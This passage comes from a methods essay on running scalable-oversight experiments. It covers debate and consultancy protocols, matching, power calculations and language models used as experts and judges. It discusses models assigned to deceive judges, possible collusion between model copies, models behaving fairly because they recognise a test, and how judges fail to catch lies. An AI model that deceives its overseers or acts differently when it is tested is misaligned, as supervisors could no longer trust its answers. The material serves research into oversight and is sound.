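Vernon Smith advised experimenters against calling an imaginary good "wheat", because participants might have feelings about wheat that the payment table does not capture. Many economists still write instructions about "Player A" and "Player B". Gneezy questions this habit in *Experimental methods* (2026) and distinguishes three kinds of label: abstract, meaningful (such as "buyer" and "seller"), and evocative (such as "bribe").

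Meaningful labels can help people understand the task. Gneezy describes an experiment in which Enke and colleagues asked participants to solve a logic puzzle about checking whether a rule holds. About 20% of participants solved it when it concerned cards and colours, and about 60% when it concerned the drinking age in a bar. Raising the reward to several months' salary made no significant difference. The effects of evocative labels are harder to predict. Barr and Serra found that participants offered fewer bribes when the instructions called them bribes, while Abbink and Hennig-Schmidt found no difference in a similar game.

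For a debate, "the debater for answer B" is a sensible label because it tells participants more than "Player 2" does, without making them feel guilty as "the liar" might. Labels can also bias comparisons between protocols. Burnham and colleagues found that players trusted each other more when the instructions called them "partners" rather than "opponents". Similarly, "consultant" may suggest a trustworthy professional, and "debater" someone with an agenda. If judges trust consultants too much, the label could be part of the reason. An experimenter can check by calling both roles "advocates".

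### A number, a text or real expertise

The simplest way to give experts an advantage is to show them a number that the judge cannot see. Albertazzi and colleagues used whole numbers from −100 to 100, and the judge had to guess whether the number was positive or negative. As in Cai and Wang's game, the experimenter can work out the equilibria in advance. Rounds are short enough that 30 fitted into a session of about 80 minutes. But the experts can only report a number, so the game leaves out the quotations, rebuttals and questions that debate depends on.

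Restricting experts to numbers might also distort their behaviour. In earlier cheap-talk experiments, senders exaggerated and revealed more than theory predicts, and they may have exaggerated because they could send only numbers. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, let senders write text instead and found that both patterns persisted. This makes it more reasonable to apply lessons from number games to written arguments, although unverifiable text is still very different from a debate with genuine quotations.

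Hiding a text from the judge gives experts something to argue about, and the experimenter still controls who has read it. However, the expert's only advantage is having read more of the text. The judge can understand any passage the expert quotes and may reason just as well. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to experts who are also better at reasoning or persuasion.

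Real expertise covers those differences too. Carro and colleagues had a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue before judges with no special knowledge of the subject. The questions concerned developments that few of the judges would know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). This design gives the experimenter less control. Nobody can say exactly how much more the expert knows, and some judges may already know the answer, so the experimenter has to ask for their opinions before the debate. A dishonest expert can also invent a fact that the judge can't check, whereas the software in the New York experiment marked genuine quotations.

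These methods suit different stages of research. A number is best for testing a theoretical prediction, and a hidden text is best for comparing protocols under controlled conditions. Real expertise provides a harder test but gives the experimenter less control, so it is worth using once a protocol has done well with a hidden text.

### Why an assigned liar does not break the rule against deception

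Economists forbid experimenters to deceive participants, but the rule does not cover what participants tell one another. Experiments can therefore pay participants to lie to each other.

Gneezy traces the rule against deception to Smith and Charles Plott, two founders of experimental economics. Smith later wrote that "my real reason was that it is immoral", but there are practical reasons too. A payment table has no effect on people who doubt they will be paid. Deceived participants may also distrust the next experimenter. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested this by deceiving some participants, telling them so afterwards and inviting them to another experiment. Significantly fewer of the deceived participants came back, and many of those who returned behaved differently. The journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider papers that involve deception.

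Gneezy quotes the economist John Hey on the "world of difference" between not telling participants something and telling them something false. The experimenter in a debate may therefore conceal which expert is defending the false answer, as long as the judge knows that one of them is and that both profit from winning. In consultancy, the judge should know that a coin toss decided which answer the consultant defends. The consultant can then lie without the experimenter having said anything false.

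Describing the consultant as a neutral adviser would break the rule, as would telling judges that they are talking to a person when they are talking to a program. Eckel and Wilson told their participants in advance that they would sometimes play against a simulated opponent. Saying nothing about how the experts earn money would be a grey area, and a survey by Charness, Samek and van de Ven found that researchers disagree about such cases.

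Telling judges that half the consultants are dishonest makes them suspicious. Users of an AI assistant get no such warning and may be much easier to fool. An experimenter can make judges less suspicious without deceiving them by making only one consultant in ten dishonest and saying so, but the experiment would then have to be much larger to produce enough lies to study.

Gneezy would relax the rule against deception online, allowing some misleading omissions but no outright lies, because participants there have probably already encountered deception in psychology studies. This is less attractive for oversight experiments, which measure the judge's trust. If a judge doubts both the experimenter and the expert, researchers cannot tell from the data which doubt led to the verdict.

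### Partners, strangers and perfect strangers

People need practice to judge or argue well, so experimenters often run several rounds. Partner matching keeps the same people together throughout. Stranger matching regroups them at random each round, so they may meet again without knowing it. Perfect-stranger matching ensures that nobody meets the same person twice.

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, used regrouping to separate two explanations of why people cooperate less over repeated rounds. They might be learning how the game works, or they might be cooperating early to encourage others. In his public goods game, five players divide tokens between a private account and a common fund. Each token in the fund pays half a token to every player, so contributing one costs the player half a token but earns the group two and a half. A player who cares only about money should contribute nothing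 if there is a single round, but might gain by contributing over several rounds with the same people if this encourages them to contribute too.

Partners should therefore contribute more than strangers, but Andreoni found the opposite. In *Partners versus Strangers* (2008), Andreoni and Croson summarised 13 comparisons. Partners contributed more in five, strangers in four, and the other four found no difference. The most convincing explanation they found is that strangers behave less predictably, without being more or less generous on average. They add that people need several repeated games to learn to build a reputation. They still recommend strangers for testing predictions about a single encounter.

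One reason for the muddle may be that "strangers" often meet again. *Perfect and Imperfect Strangers in Social Dilemmas* (Ghidoni, Cleave and Suetens, 2018) varied how likely this was to happen. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated received 150 points each, and two who defected 68 each. If only one defected, the defector received 210 and the cooperator 30.

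| How participants met | Chance of meeting the same person in the next round | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs within groups of four | 33% | 30% |
| Random pairs within groups of six | 20% | 16% |
| Perfect strangers | 0% | 18% |

People in groups of four cooperated more in the first round, before they had interacted, but the difference disappeared in the last round, when no future rounds remained. This suggests that they were thinking about their reputation within the group. Ghidoni and colleagues also compared 23 versions of the public goods game from earlier experiments. Contributions were about 15 percentage points higher where the chance of meeting a group member again in the next round was above 20%.

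Debate experiments can easily exceed that 20% figure. If three judges and six experts regroup at random, each judge has a 60% chance of meeting at least one of the same two experts in the next round. Bringing that chance just below 20% takes about 20 experts, and therefore ten judges. Perfect-stranger matching over ten rounds also needs at least 30 people, because each judge must meet 20 different experts. The 20% figure comes from cooperation games, so it is only a rough guide to debate.

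Hiding names helps keep participants anonymous, but they may recognise each other's writing. Michael and colleagues asked participants after each debate whether they could guess who else had taken part. Researchers could use the answers to check whether people matched as strangers had identified each other.

### What reputation does to honesty

Pairing an expert with the same judge over repeated rounds may not make the expert more honest. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, studied cheap talk in continuing relationships, where honesty can be an equilibrium because the receiver can stop trusting a sender who lies. Outcomes were still closer to uninformative babbling than they usually are in one-off games, because the players failed to agree on how to share the gains from honest information. Honesty emerged when they could coordinate on giving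 the sender a share, which Wilson and Vespa call an "information rent".

Reputation also depends on people finding out about lies. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) used a financial market game to compare lies that investors could later detect with lies that the liar could always deny. When players could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones. In scalable oversight, supervisors outside the laboratory may never learn the right answer, so an experiment that reveals it after every round lets reputation work much better than it would in practice.

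Repeated meetings can also undermine the payment scheme. An expert defending a false answer before a familiar judge may admit that the case is weak, losing $10 but gaining enough trust to win the next two debates. The experimenter can then no longer assume that the expert was trying to win that debate. Two experts who keep meeting might learn to go easy on each other, particularly under the logarithmic scores that favour a stalemate. Regrouping participants makes both strategies less profitable.

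Matching participants with strangers in each round removes the effects of reputation, so it is better for testing whether a protocol works in a single debate. But some AI systems will have long relationships with their supervisors, and this design cannot show how those relationships would go.

| Matching | What participants can learn | Similar use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | How far to trust this particular person, and how to exploit their trust | A company that relies on one model for months and records its mistakes |
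| Strangers | How the task works and how honest people generally are | Raters who see unlabelled answers from a changing set of models |
| Perfect strangers | The same, with no prospect of meeting again | A member of the public who consults a system once |

The comparison is imperfect because relationships with AI systems can be one-sided. A user may have relied on a model for a year, while a model that keeps no memory of its users starts each conversation with no record of that person. An experimenter can imitate this by showing judges each expert's record under a fixed pseudonym while telling the experts nothing about the judge. Two copies of one model in a debate have more in common than any human partners do, so an experiment with human strangers provides little evidence about whether the copies would collude.

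### A few practised judges or many new ones

Michael and colleagues gave a small pool of participants a lot of practice. The 19 participants made 413 judgments over about seven months, or roughly 22 each. They learned the correct answer after every judgment and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. The researchers wanted to get as close as possible, with the limited data they could collect, to an equilibrium in which neither judges nor experts could easily do better.

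Judges usually decided against an expert they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. In the feedback sessions, judges learned to ask consultants for evidence against the other answer, a request that is harder to dodge than one for evidence in its favour. Experts also learned tricks, such as appearing cooperative when a judge grew suspicious.

Practice can also bias a comparison. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June. When the regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at debates between people but still getting used to consultancy. Some of debate's advantage could therefore reflect familiarity. Alternatively, the order could have favored consultancy, if judges had become better at spotting lies before they met their first consultant. An experimenter can avoid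 the problem by having both protocols ready at the start and randomly choosing which one to use for each question.

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, each of 507 people judged a single case, so judges could not apply what they learned in one debate to another. This design measures how well people judge without practice, but not whether they would improve with it, and some mistakes may come from misunderstanding the procedure. It is also much easier to run with a language model as the expert, because with human experts every new judge needs two people who have read the story and are free to argue.

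Whether to use first-time or experienced judges depends on who will supervise the system. A member of the public resembles a first-time judge, while a company's safety staff would presumably have training. One compromise is to give each judge a few practice debates with the correct answers, then several scored debates without them, much like training a supervisor on known cases before moving to unknown ones.

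With partner matching, the experimenter would also want to know whether judges had learned about the task or about their particular experts. Andreoni's public goods experiment suggests a way to test this. After ten rounds, he told some participants that the game would start again. Contributions, which had been falling, then rose, and much more among partners than among strangers, so learning the rules could not have been the only reason for the earlier decline. In a debate experiment, the experimenter could replace the experts halfway through. If the judges' accuracy then drops, part of what they had learned was about the old experts.

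### How many judgments are enough?

Suppose an experimenter expects judges to be right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies, the rates in New York. The usual statistical test, at the 5% level, reports a difference in one experiment in 20 when there is none. The experimenter also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten points. If all judgments are independent, the number needed under each protocol is

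$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.84 \times 0.16 + 0.74 \times 0.26\,]}{(0.84-0.74)^2} \approx 260.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 in the first bracket from the 80% power. (It only happens to match the accuracy rate.)

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careful judge tends to be right more often than a careless one. The intra-judge correlation, $\rho$, measures this dependence. It is 0 if one verdict doesn't help predict the judge's next, and 1 if each judge gets everything right or everything wrong. If each judge makes $m$ judgments, the experiment needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgments as it would if they were all independent. With ten judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each protocol needs about 490 judgments instead of 260.

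| Judgments per judge | Multiplier | Judgments per protocol | Judges per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 260 | 260 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 360 | 72 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 490 | 49 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 740 | 37 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,510 | 30 |

Having each judge evaluate more debates reduces the number of judges needed at first, but additional debates soon bring little benefit. At this correlation, an experiment with fewer than about 26 judges per protocol cannot reach 80% power, no matter how many debates each judge evaluates.

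A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows judges to differ in skill. Its estimates imply a correlation of about 0.03 for debates between people and 0.09 for consultancies with people, though 19 participants are too few to determine either precisely. For consultancies with GPT-4, the correlation is about 0.3, so some judges did much better than others.

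Having every judge use both protocols helps, because a judge who is good at both then raises both averages. If skill carried over completely, with the same correlation of 0.1, about 230 judgments per protocol would be enough, and 24 judges could supply them by judging ten debates and ten consultancies each. In practice, skill carries over only partly, and the New York estimates suggest that judges differed in how well they coped with consultancy specifically. The experimenter should also randomise the order of the protocols, since practice in one may help with the other.

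The New York comparison used 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Even if these had all been independent, an experiment of that size would detect a true ten-point difference only about half the time. Michael and colleagues did find a significant difference after allowing for differences between judges, but the p-value was 0.0487, just under the 5% threshold. A larger experiment could easily find a smaller advantage for debate.

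Verdicts can also be correlated because they concern the same story, since an unusually easy story would make all of them more likely to be correct. Michael and colleagues found that verdicts on the same story were hardly more alike than verdicts in general. Giving each judge a single case does not remove the risk of such correlation. The questions in Carro and colleagues' experiments covered ten topics, with about 50 human judgments per topic, so a topic that most people found easy would have affected many judgments at once.

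People who take part together may also influence each other. Frechette (2012), in *Session-effects in the laboratory*, warns that observations from the same session may be more alike than observations from different sessions, and that the standard remedies are sometimes inadequate. A common remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which allows for correlation within specified groups when calculating a result's uncertainty. Kim (2022) argues that the experiment's design should determine these groups, which will usually be individual participants or the people who decide together. Clustering by session does not remove effects specific to a session, and can make a difference look significant when it is not.

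Regrouping participants makes this harder, because each person's behaviour can spread through the people they meet. A judge who has just fallen for a lie may be too suspicious of the next expert, who then changes tactics with the judge after that. Ghidoni and colleagues clustered by matching group, the set of people who could meet one another. Their 66 participants, in groups of six, gave 11 independent groups. Albertazzi and colleagues regrouped their participants at random for 30 rounds. Their 64 judges made 1,920 decisions, yet they considered the number of independent observations too small for simple tests of averages and used methods that allow for repeated decisions by the same people. By the strictest count, the New York experiment has only one independent group, because all its participants belonged to the same pool.

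The obvious solution is to divide participants into several pools that never mix, but participants in small pools can still form reputations. With 90 people, an experimenter could form ten pools of nine, in which a judge has a 60% chance of meeting a familiar expert in the next round, or three pools of 30, in which the chance is just under 20%. Ten pools give a much better estimate of how much results vary between groups, while three come closer to testing one-off debates. An experimenter who needs both practised judges and one-off debates will have to recruit more people.

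## When should a computer play one of the roles?

Having a computer play the experts would ease the shortage of people, because it can debate before any number of judges without breaks. Economists used computer players long before language models could produce arguments, though mostly to control one side of a game. March (2019) reviewed 90 such experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

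### What a computer player controls

Experimenters most often use a computer player to fix one side's strategy, which makes the other side's behaviour easier to interpret. In some laboratory markets, sellers post prices and a program does all the buying, accepting any price below a set value. Human buyers sometimes refuse a high price even when they would profit from paying it. This restrains sellers, so replacing human buyers with a program can change how the market works. Replacing the judge in a debate could have a similar effect. Judges in New York usually decided against an expert they had caught lying. With a program that only weighed the quotations, experts would not face that punishment and might lie more.

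Using a computer as the other player can also remove feelings towards that player. Houser and Kurzban had people play a public goods game with programs that repeated choices from an earlier session. Nobody benefits when a program earns money, so players have no reason to be generous. March reports that people in such experiments contribute about half as much as they do with human partners. About half of what people contribute with human partners therefore seems to come from feelings towards other people, and the rest from confusion about the game.

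This method could help explain why Cai and Wang's senders were more truthful than theory predicts. Suppose the receiver is a program that always believes the message and earns nothing, and the sender knows this. When $d$ is 4, a sender who sees a 1 earns 110 points by reporting a 5 and about 40 by reporting the truth. A sender who still reports a 1 either has not worked out the game or is unwilling to lie even to a machine.

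Finally, a program can play a type of person who rarely turns up in a laboratory. Andreoni and Miller tested whether people cooperate more when their opponent might be someone who always returns cooperation. They included programs that copied the other player's last move among the opponents, told participants how likely they were to meet one, and found that cooperation rose with that likelihood. For oversight, the useful type might be an expert who is honest in nine debates and lies in the tenth, or one who tells 200 judges the same lie in the same words, so that any difference between their verdicts must come from the judges. But a fixed script cannot answer unexpected questions, so it suits protocols in which the judge only reads.

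### A script, a trained debater and a commercial model

*A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) sorts experiments on people and AI into four types. In a conceptual experiment, the AI is only a label, as in a hypothetical scenario. In a stylized experiment, the AI is real but was built solely for the study. The other two types use an AI that exists for other purposes. The experiment is quasi-natural if it takes place in a controlled setting, and natural if it takes place where people ordinarily use the system.

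| Type | Example from oversight | Control over the AI | Resemblance to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | People read about an AI debate and say whether they would trust the verdict | None needed | Lowest |
| Stylized | A scripted liar argues before paid judges | High | Low |
| Quasi-natural | A commercial language model argues before paid judges | Moderate | High |
| Natural | A company tries out debate in its reviewers' daily work | Low | Highest |

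A debater trained for a single experiment is harder to classify, because it meets the test for a stylized experiment but usually starts out as a general-purpose model. Alekseev and Strobel class an experiment by Leib and colleagues as quasi-natural, even though the researchers had fine-tuned its language model, GPT-J, on advice written by participants. Researchers who train a debater control what it gets rewarded for, but the debater keeps the knowledge and habits of the model they started with.

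Commercial models and scripted players can complement each other. If judges keep believing a commercial model's lies, the experimenter won't know whether its fluency, confidence or choice of quotations is responsible. With a scripted liar, the experimenter can vary one of these at a time.

### What participants need to know

The rule against deception requires the experimenter to tell participants when they are playing against a computer, and March excluded experiments that hid this. Most of the experiments that remained also explained the program's strategy in detail. An experimenter can't explain a language model's strategy in such detail, but can describe its instructions. In consultancy, the experimenter should tell judges about the coin toss, the model, and its instructions to persuade them.

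Participants may also need to know who gets the program's winnings. Yamakawa and Okano found that people contributed more to a public good when some participants received the money that a computer player earned. In a pricing experiment, Werner told people that the algorithm "acts in the interest of another participant". A judge might feel worse about rejecting a model's answer if a person in the next room loses $10 as a result.

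Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can greatly change how they respond. In a field experiment that Alekseev and Strobel describe, a Chinese finance company's chatbot sold loan extensions as well as its best human staff, but sales fell by about 80% when customers learned that the caller was a machine. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, however, advice to cheat in a die-rolling game had the same effect whether it came from a model or a person, and whether or not participants knew which. Oversight experiments lose little realism by telling participants that a machine is playing a role, since people who supervise an AI system will know that it is an AI.

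### How people play against language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. This target can never exceed 67, so nobody should choose more than that. If nobody does, the target cannot exceed 44, and so on down to the equilibrium, in which everyone chooses zero. The students played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude.

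The students' average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Against people, 4.2% chose zero, compared with 15.3%, or 11 students, against the models. Six of the 11 said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing a number that let everyone share the prize.

Some of this difference may come from practice, because every student played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game was also the first task. Without that session, the gap in average choices shrinks from about six points to four and is no longer statistically significant, though zeros remain more common against the models. The instructions were also a little confusing, because they described the opponents as anonymous participants "from this session" and then asked students to suppose that these participants were language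 models.

Both models had chosen 50. Any number below 50 beats two 50s, so the students who overestimated the models lost nothing. But a judge who overestimates a model in a debate may accept a false answer because it seems too well reasoned to be wrong.

People may also be less considerate towards machines. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with games in which players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. Participants cooperated less with an AI partner than with a human one, though they did not distrust it. March also found in the earlier literature that people generally behave more selfishly against computers, and closer to what theory predicts.

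Replacing the judge with a computer could affect a debate more than replacing an expert, because a human expert who dislikes deceiving people may not mind deceiving a program. A judge who earns money for being right has less reason to be kind to an expert, whether human or computer, although some judges may hesitate to cost a person $10.

An experimenter can separate the effect of knowing that the expert is a machine from the effect of what the machine writes. Farjam and Kirchkamp told some traders in a laboratory market that algorithms might be present. Price bubbles were smaller than when traders knew that everyone was human, although only people traded in both cases. In a debate experiment, the experimenter could tell half the judges only that each expert is either a person or a language model, and tell the other half which one it is. If the judges who aren't told are more accurate with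 one kind of expert, the difference must come from the arguments, or from guesses the arguments prompt about who wrote them. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of the label. This involves no deception as long as both kinds of expert take part.

### What is a model expert trying to achieve?

Promising a language model $10 for a particular verdict does not give it the incentive it would give a person. The model's goals come from its training and instructions, which may conflict. An instruction to win at all costs may have little effect on a model trained to be honest. If the model assigned to argue for the false answer then loses, the protocol may look safe only because the model did not argue as well as it could. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the instruction worked.

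Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose estimating a model's preferences from its choices in the games that economists use to study people. In their trial, GPT-4o played three kinds of game, each with six sets of payoffs, in fifty sessions. One was the trust game, in which a player hands over money that grows in the other's hands and hopes to get some of it back. The researchers recorded what the model chose and what it predicted the other player would do. They then looked for the utility function that best explained the choices. In its standard form, a player who earns $x$ while the other earns $y$ has the utility

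$$U = x - \alpha\max(y-x,\,0) - \beta\max(x-y,\,0).$$

Here, $\alpha$ measures envy, or dislike of being behind, and $\beta$ measures guilt, or dislike of being ahead. GPT-4o's envy was close to that of people, at 0.18 compared with 0.16, but its guilt was 0.67 compared with 0.24. (The full model has a third term for Kantian reasoning, meaning a preference for acting as one would want everyone to act. Its weight was 0.10 in people and about zero in GPT-4o.)

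We can apply these numbers to a consultant defending a false answer. If the judge believes the answer, the consultant gets $10 and the judge gets nothing; otherwise, the payments are reversed.

| | Utility if the judge is deceived | Utility if the judge is right | Motive to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 10 − 2.4 = 7.6 | 0 − 1.6 = −1.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 | 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 | 5.1 |

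On these estimates, GPT-4o would still prefer to deceive the judge, but its incentive to do so would be little more than half that of a typical person. An experiment that used it as the liar might therefore underestimate the danger.

However, the calculation assumes that the model responds to payoffs, and Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices barely changed when the payoffs did. Because the equation explains every choice by its payoffs, it will give a high guilt estimate for a model that cooperates regardless of what is at stake. Before relying on the estimate, the experimenter should check that the model stops cooperating when cooperation lowers its payoff enough.

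Telling GPT-4o to be selfish or to reason like a Kantian changed its average behaviour only modestly and did not make it more sensitive to payoffs. Further training worked better. After training on a few hundred artificial examples of what a purely selfish or a partly Kantian player would choose, the models' estimated preferences moved towards that player's. In a debate experiment, such training would be the nearest equivalent to a payment table.

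Instructions had more effect on a newer model in a different game. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in a market that resembles car repair. The customer has a big or a small problem and cannot tell which. The expert can tell, and can cheat by doing too little work, doing too much, or charging for work not done. Experts given no goal and experts told to be selfish both tried to cheat when the rules allowed it. In single encounters, telling experts to care about inequality or about everyone's total gain almost eliminated cheating. The two experiments used different models, games and instructions, so neither shows how well instructions will work on another model in a debate.

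The most direct check is to vary the instructions in the debate itself. Researchers could tell one group of model experts to win by any means, and another to defend the assigned answer without stating anything false. If the false side does equally well in both groups, the instruction to win probably added little. Researchers can also push a model towards persuasion by having it generate several arguments and keeping the most persuasive one.

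A model might also recognise a famous game and play fairly because it is being tested. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing new payoffs and descriptions from a very large set, and treating fairness that never varies with the payoffs as a warning sign. They also suggest repeating the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change. This matters for debate experiments that run for months, because the provider may update the model partway through.

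### Experiments with language models as the only judges

When models play the judge as well as the experts, an experiment needs no human participants and can cover far more questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of 128 questions, using about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model, played the experts, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. These models are now far behind the best, so the exact results are mainly of historical interest.

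Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with direct answering, debate helped all but the weakest judge when the experts had an article that the judge could not see, but letting the judge read the article helped more. When the judge could see everything the experts saw, one of the weaker judges did slightly better with debate than with direct answering, another showed no significant change, and the weakest did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

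Kenton and colleagues also had the expert defend the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In open consultancy, judges were as likely to accept the expert's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

Judge accuracy alone can hide this advantage. Suppose the expert is right 88% of the time. A judge who always agrees is also right 88% of the time and catches no errors. A judge who accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is right only 85% of the time. But if a developer used the verdicts to train the expert, the first judge would reward every mistake, while the second would reward only half of them.

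Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters' honesty training may have weakened the dishonest side. They tried to strengthen the debaters by generating four arguments and keeping the one that Gemini Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive. The debaters won more often as a result, but judges were no more accurate.

Two experiments from 2026 examine more closely what helps a model judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Nothing is hidden from the judge, and neither debater has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The experiment compares this debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

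The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well the judge identifies incorrect ones. A judge who calls everything correct therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct. The researchers also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

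| Experts | Judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

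The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues cannot tell whether a good critic would help a judge that does not check, because they had only five pairings and none combined the two.

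The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit. In the successful pairings, removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged, so a single criticism might replace a full debate at much lower cost, at least when the critic is honest. A dishonest critic could attack a correct solution, and the proposer would then need a chance to reply.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question whether the experts should be opponents in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In debate, each model defended its original answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. In a third protocol, double consultancy, each model wrote its case without seeing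 the other's. Averaged over all conditions, the weaker judge models scored as follows.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But the winning protocol is less impressive than it looks, because always trusting the stronger expert would have scored 64.6%. The judge also had little to do, since the experts nearly always ended in agreement. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. It was still wrong on about 37% of the questions, so on at least a third of the questions, one expert must have persuaded the other to abandon the right answer.

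The experiment therefore mostly measured how often two cooperative models agree on the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith, but debate was designed for experts who may not. Two dishonest models could agree on a lie, and a judge who accepts every agreement would accept it.

Despite their different conclusions, both experiments suggest that a second, independent opinion helps a model judge more than a long exchange does. One critic's opening helped as much as a full debate, and two separate cases helped more than a debate between the same experts. Human judges might gain more from rebuttals than model judges do, because they can lose track of a technical argument and need someone to point out the flaw. They might also gain less, because they tire of reading.

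### When a model can stand in for a human judge

These experiments test the right kind of judge if the eventual supervisor will be a model, as when developers use one model to score another's training answers. For a human supervisor, the results are useful only insofar as people would react as the models do. Carro and colleagues found that debate led people, but not the weaker models tested, to correct their judgments.

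Models also often behave differently from people in strategic games. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, compiled 15 studies and found that models are mostly fairer, more cooperative, or closer to equilibrium than people. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo took many of the findings from abstracts, which rarely reported how large the differences were.

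Teo's explanation is that a person's choice equals the theoretical solution plus a correction, $\delta$, that reflects limited human reasoning. On this account, a model has seen the solutions to famous games in its training data and reproduces them without the correction, so it can stand in for people only in games where $\delta$ is small. Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation. In theory, nobody cooperates in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so GPT-3.5's cooperation rate of 65% is further from the solution than the human rate of 37%. ChatGPT and Claude also chose 50 in the guessing game, where the solution is zero and students playing one another averaged 29.

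Machines also don't all differ from people in the same direction, so an experimenter can't correct a model's results by a standard amount. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained simple learning algorithms on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the algorithms tended to cooperate less than people. Newer models may not be better substitutes for people. One study in Teo's collection found that models with stronger reasoning made offers in the ultimatum game that were closer to the theoretical prediction and further from what people offer.

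In the car-repair market, Erlei and Meub found that GPT-5.1 customers looked at how low the prices were and ignored the expert's motives. This weakness matters more for judging. When customers can see which treatment they received, they can work out the expert's motives from the prices. If a small repair costs the expert $2 and sells for $5, and a big one costs $6 and sells for $7, the expert earns $3 on the small repair and only $1 on the big one, and so has a reason to recommend the small one to everybody. A judge who ignored motives in the same way would weigh a consultant's arguments without considering why the consultant was making them. Human judges may do so too, but the judges in New York learned to ask for evidence against the consultant's answer.

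Model judges have other biases. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, they often favoured the answer in a particular position, and may have favoured arguments from their own family of models. Randomising the order of the answers corrects for the position bias, and using experts from a different model family reduces the other. A thousand verdicts from one model may also look like a large sample, but they come from a single judge and show little about how much human judges would differ from one another.

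To be useful, a computer stand-in needs to show the same difference in accuracy between protocols as people do, even if it is less accurate overall. Suppose people are right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. A model that scores 70% and 60% is a poor judge, but it still shows which protocol works better. A model that scores 79% in both is useless for comparing the protocols, even though it matches the human average.

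Checking this requires human judges. Detecting a ten-point difference between protocols takes about 260 independent human judgments per protocol, as many as the experiment the model was supposed to replace. A model judge therefore saves little work when comparing only two protocols. It saves much more with 20 variants, because the experimenter can check the model against people on two of them, use it to screen the rest, and then test the most promising ones with people. The single criticism that worked as well as a full debate would be a good candidate for testing with people, since it would also give them much less to read.

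## Do two opposed experts inform a judge better than one in economics experiments?

Long before anyone proposed debate for AI systems, economists were asking whether a second, opposed expert helps a judge. A typical experiment compares a single biased expert, which resembles consultancy, with two experts who want opposite things, which resembles debate. Although the experts usually send only numbers or other simple messages, these games show how judges cope with advice from people who profit by misleading them. A second expert made hardly any difference in some games and halved the judges' errors in others.

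### What a second expert can add in theory

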